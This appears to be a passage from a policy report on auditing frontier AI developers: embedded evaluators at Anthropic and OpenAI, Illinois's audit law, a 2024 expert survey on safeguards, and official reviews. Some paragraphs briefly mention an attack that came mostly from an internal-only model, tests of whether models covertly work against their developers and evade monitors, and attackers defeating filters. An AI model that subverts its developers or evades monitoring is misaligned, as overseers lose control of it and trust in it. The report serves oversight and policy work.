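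METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It depends more on future access. In a footnote, the investigators say they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An unpaid auditor can therefore still have something to lose by displeasing the company, so the value of pleasing the company in the Gujarat formula is above zero even without a fee.

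OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so METR paraphrased other passages. METR says that, apart from this limit and the removals noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

### Embedded evaluators

In response to the break-in, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI each pledged in September 2026 to give independent evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. The two companies carried out their pledges quite differently.

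Anthropic went first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work and that SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture were also acting as evaluators. Anthropic argues that evaluators shouldn't depend on the company they assess or hold shares in it. It provides METR's six staff with desks and equipment and can require some sensitive findings to be redacted, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But it can't veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

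A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) give some of the terms, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes others.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
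|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people | Six weeks | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risk assessments | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Whether models covertly work against their developers |
| Access | Employee-like, with internal tools | Selected models, tests and transcripts | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Company's power over the report | Can require redactions; no veto | Can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Can request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
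| Can evaluators explain the limits? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends. In return, Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which is an easy and effective way to discourage unreasonable refusals.

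The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction. The July attack came mostly from such a model, so Transluce could not include a similar finding in its public report. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would still see the finding, because the committee gets an unredacted copy. Whether that is enough depends on how willing the committee is to act.

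Under its terms, Apollo Research can't publish something an OpenAI employee said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo Research can report the refusal. The rule guards against publishing rumours, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence from the people most likely to know about a problem.

Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say OpenAI has fallen well short of its promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees, mostly ones OpenAI has approved in advance. Von Arx argues that this access matters because employees can tell outsiders what the outsiders are missing.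 OpenAI responded that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other staff.

Mowshowitz agrees that the terms don't meet the pledge but welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, since OpenAI undertook it voluntarily. One assessor, METR, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Another, Goodfire, will study models' internals mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it isn't an audit under the definition used here.

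Apollo Research's assessment comes closest to an external audit because it will test four stated claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting their developers and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt. An outsider can find such claims false, which is harder to do with only a general invitation to investigate.

Anthropic's written terms are more generous, but the first results show their limits. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its main conclusions about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

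Readers of that report have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check its reasoning. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since details of how to speed up AI research are valuable and possibly dangerous in other hands. But Anthropic is also the company being assessed. A second evaluator with the same access could read the full evidence and state publicly whether it supports the conclusions, without revealing anything to competitors.

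The timing of publication can matter as much as redaction. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. Such a delay is normal for security flaws, but it makes less sense for a finding that a company broke its own rules, because it then mostly protects the company.

### Illinois's audit duty

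All of these arrangements are voluntary, and a company can end or decline to renew them. But Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

A legal duty to be audited covers companies that would never invite an auditor in. It also creates a market for auditors, because every large developer will need one each year and few organisations have the expertise. Most of those that do already work with the companies they would audit. METR, for instance, accepts access and computing credits from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

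The evidence from Gujarat suggests that before 2028 the state could assign auditors itself, pay them from a fund that developers finance, and have a second team repeat part of each audit. If developers choose and pay their auditors and nobody repeats the work, those auditors will have much the same incentives as Gujarat's did before the trial. New York City's experience suggests that the state should also keep its own list of the developers the law covers and check that each one has filed a report.

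## What surveyed experts and official reviews conclude

The case for audit laws like Illinois's rests largely on expert judgement, because nobody has yet measured how compulsory audits affect AI companies' safety. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for instance, predicts that audits would make users safer if they are "well-executed and scaled". Surveys show how many experts share such predictions, and official reviews compare them with published research.

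### The 2024 survey

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of experts on 27 measures that developers of large models could take. The researchers invited 303 people who worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 76 completed the survey in August 2024.

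Respondents considered four risks drawn from the EU's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public health and safety such as biological weapons, and harmful bias. For each risk, they rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that a measure would effectively reduce it. They could also answer "I don't know" or "not feasible". The agreement figure is the share who chose either of the two positive answers. Each measure has four such figures, one per risk, so the researchers reported ranges. They singled out eight measures as priorities:

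| Measure | Agreement across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Incident reporting and sharing of security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Third-party audit of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Outside assessment of the company's testing | 63–83% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Internal risk governance, such as a board risk committee | 59–79% |
| Risk limits set by a third party that trigger a halt | 51–78% |
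| Filtering of inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

Respondents also picked the ten measures they thought would work best together. Almost two thirds included third-party audits, more than chose any other measure.

In the survey, incident reporting means that a company tells governments and others about harms, near misses and security threats. This is different from user reporting. The survey covered neither user reporting nor human review, so it can't be used to rank them. Before a workshop in June 2024, 15 people rated a longer list of 37 measures, which included banning or restricting users with a history of misuse. That measure was among the five lowest rated, and one participant objected that opening a new account is too easy. The Tumbler Ridge attacker, for example, had a second account that OpenAI failed to detect.

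Filtering had the widest range of the eight measures, at 33 percentage points. In their comments, respondents expected filters to work better against weapons and cyber threats, where harmful content is easier to define, than against bias or threats to democracy. The classifier experiments are consistent with this, since their best results concern weapons.

### What agreement measures

The share of experts who agree that a measure is effective shows how many think it would help, but not how much. Suppose 90 of 100 experts expect one measure to cut a risk by 5%, and the other ten expect no benefit. Sixty expect a second measure to halve the risk, and 40 expect no benefit. If everyone who expects some benefit agrees that the measure is effective, the first gets 90% agreement and the second 60%, even though the average expected reduction is 4.5% for the first and 30% for the second.

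The workshop participants had been asked more directly how effective each measure would be, and no measure was rated "extremely effective" by a majority. High agreement in the main survey may therefore coexist with modest expectations of how well the measures would work.

The wording of the items may also have affected the ranking. The workshop list treated incident reports and security information sharing as separate measures, and neither reached the top five. The main survey combined them, and the combination came first. Combined items have an advantage because someone who values only one of the two measures can still agree with the pair. But the workshop group was small and its members were not the people surveyed later, so this may not explain the change.

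In the survey's most important instruction, Uuk and colleagues told respondents to imagine that the law already required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a capable regulator supervised them. This let experts judge the measures themselves without guessing how well governments would enforce them, but it helped some measures more than others. An audit's main weaknesses are that the company may choose a lenient auditor, withhold evidence or ignore the result, and a competent regulator would prevent much of that. Even an excellent regulator would not stop attackers from finding ways around a filter, which is a filter's main weakness. The survey therefore compared audits at their best with filters under fairly normal conditions.

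Several respondents said their answers depended on major conditions about how the measures would be implemented, and the researchers acknowledge that the survey may overstate the measures' practical effect. The evidence from Gujarat and New York City shows how far an audit can fall short when those conditions aren't met.

At least 91% of respondents considered each measure feasible, and 98% considered third-party audits feasible. But they judged only whether scientific and technical understanding was mature enough, so the ratings don't show whether there are enough qualified auditors to do the audits.

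### Who answered

Uuk and colleagues chose whom to invite using influential papers, recommendations from colleagues and their own professional networks, so a different team might have invited different people. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter regulation of AI.

People in industry were also much less likely to reply. They made up 17.2% of those invited but only 7.9% (six people) of those who answered. These figures imply that about 12% of the invited industry experts took part, compared with 27% of academics and 29% of people at non-profits. Companies run the filters and review queues, so the survey included few of the people who know most about how these work in practice. Many academics and non-profit researchers would like more access to companies' models, and some would carry out the audits.

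This imbalance probably doesn't explain the support for audits. Even if all six industry respondents rejected audits and industry had made up its full 17.2% of the sample, agreement would have ranged from about 56% to 78%, still a majority for every risk. The ranking is much less certain, because the highest figures for audits (87%) and filtering (84%) differ by about two people.

The survey is also old. Its examples of leading models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and respondents answered before agents that act for hours on a user's behalf were in wide use. Message filters cover less of the risk from such agents, and incident reporting might matter more. Nobody knows whether the same experts would now favor filters less and incident reporting more.

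### Later surveys

No later survey appears to have repeated the 2024 questions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is the closest successor in size and breadth. It surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, a series of questionnaires designed to find out where a panel agrees. The experts estimated how severe the harm from each risk would be over five years under two scenarios, one of which assumes that companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. They also judged who should be responsible for addressing each risk. The study neither confirms nor contradicts the 2024 ranking because the experts did not say which safeguards work, a question on which it calls for further research.

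For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The median expert put the yearly risk of one with at least 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. According to *Forecasting Biosecurity Risks from LLMs*, a summary of the study, the experts' forecasts fell back close to the original level with safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material.

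Unlike ratings on an agreement scale, these answers indicate the size of the expected benefit. The experts apparently thought that the two measures together would remove most of the added risk. But the combined forecast doesn't separate the effect of the AI safeguards from the effect of screening by the companies that make the genetic material. The forecasts are also opinions, and the event is too rare to check them against actual outcomes.

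Forecasts are easier to check when they predict the result of an experiment. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and forecasters to predict a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices do laboratory biology. The trial, reported in Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), found no significant difference in whether novices completed a core set of tasks. According to the institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the experts' and forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they learned the result and saw each other's forecasts. The convergence alone can't show whether the trial result or the other forecasts influenced them more. Agreement among experts on AI safeguards is similarly hard to interpret, since many of them read the same papers and attend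 the same conferences.

### The verdicts of the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 is the most detailed official review of these safeguards. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. Bengio and colleagues summarise the strengths and limits of many measures without ranking them or recommending policies:

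| Safeguard | In its favour | Reservations |
|---|---|---|
| Content filters | "Very effective" at reducing accidental harm and misuse | Need extra computing power; some attacks get past them |
| Monitoring of users | Helps developers cut off malicious users | Some misuse is hard to detect; enforcement can obstruct safety research |
| Human oversight | Essential in some safety-critical uses | Automation bias; people are often too slow |
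| Red teaming | Can adapt to the particular system | Can miss whole classes of risk; results may not be reproducible |
| Audits | A growing field with many tools | No verdict on effectiveness |

Content filters get the most favourable rating in the table, "very effective". Bengio and colleagues are more cautious in the surrounding text, where they write that monitoring and filtering prevent many unintentional harms but are imperfect, especially against attacks designed to defeat them. The same filter can deserve a high rating for accidental harm and a much lower one for deliberate misuse, because only attackers keep trying to get past it. "Very effective" is therefore too generous as a rating for both. The report gives only one citation for the rating and no error rate.

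The report notes that having a person check every decision is often impractical, for example in a chat service with millions of users. This objection applies to approving decisions in advance, and less to reviewing a small flagged share of conversations afterwards, an approach the report does not assess separately.

Red teaming gets a mixed assessment. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no problems doesn't mean the risk is low, particularly if the testers had little time or access. They add that results depend on who the testers are, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools the model can use. These points agree with the evidence from competitions and expert testing.

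The report describes what auditors do and cites researchers who argue that outside audits could make up for the weaknesses of self-regulation. It also notes that few outsiders have assessed whether companies follow their own safety frameworks, partly because most frameworks are new and no standard audit exists.

The 2026 report concludes overall that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management "remains limited", partly because companies report too few incidents for anyone to tell how well current practices reduce harm. Bengio and colleagues wrote similarly in their 2025 update that the effectiveness of current measures is often uncertain and varies over time and between applications. The 2026 report does not recommend any single safeguard as a solution. It presents defence in depth, which combines several safeguards, as stronger protection, although blind spots shared between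 the safeguards would weaken it.

The report covers research published before December 2025, so it predates the large experiment on approving an agent's commands, the break-in at Hugging Face and the embedded evaluators that followed. The experiment would probably have made the report's verdict on human oversight harsher.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published in July 2026, mainly warns that current safeguards can't keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel found dozens of governance instruments in use around the world but wrote that they "rarely measure real-world effectiveness". Although 98% of survey respondents considered third-party audits technically feasible, the panel called the institutions needed for independent assessment "embryonic".

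The survey and the two reviews share contributors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent documents would be. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report* and co-chairs the UN panel. Rishi Bommasani, who co-wrote the survey, also helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, as did at least five of the survey's named respondents. This overlap is natural in a small field and doesn't make the conclusions wrong.

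### Why the rankings and the measurements differ

The survey's respondents ranked incident reporting and outside scrutiny highest, but most of the measured results concern flagging and adversarial testing, in large part because these are easier to measure. A company can run a classifier on thousands of labelled prompts in an afternoon and count its mistakes. An incident-reporting rule works when another company learns from a report and avoids a similar failure, which may take years and leaves no obvious trace.

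One reading is that experts see problems that the measurements don't capture. Respondents said that outsiders can catch risks that a company overlooks because of its own interests. The Tumbler Ridge and GPT-4o cases support this view, since an outside assessor or a protected whistleblower might have changed the managers' decisions. If researchers mainly study what is easy to count, the published evidence will make filters look more important than they are.

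The other reading is that the experts' preference is an untested hope. Respondents supported incident reporting partly by analogy with aviation, where near-miss reporting is well regarded. But a pilot can recognise a near miss as a distinct event, while a chatbot that gradually makes someone more isolated may never produce an event to report. One respondent thought that reporting would suit sudden harms better than cumulative ones, and another warned that too many reports could overwhelm the people who receive them. The best experimental evidence for outside scrutiny comes from factories in Gujarat, not from AI companies.

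The first reading is a convincing reason to study outside scrutiny and incident reporting more closely, but a much weaker reason to assume that they work better than filters. The survey asked about ideal versions of each measure and did not ask how much harm they would prevent. The UN panel points out that waiting for clear evidence is also risky, because the evidence may arrive too late to act on. So governments may reasonably require incident reports before anyone has proved their value, especially as the reports would supply some of the missing evidence.

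California's SB 53 already requires some incident reporting, although Bengio and colleagues considered it too early to judge the effects of such laws. Researchers could use these laws to test both incident reporting and the experts' judgment of it. Before the data arrive, they could ask the experts to predict how much sooner other developers will fix a weakness once one company has reported it, then compare the predictions with the dates of the fixes.
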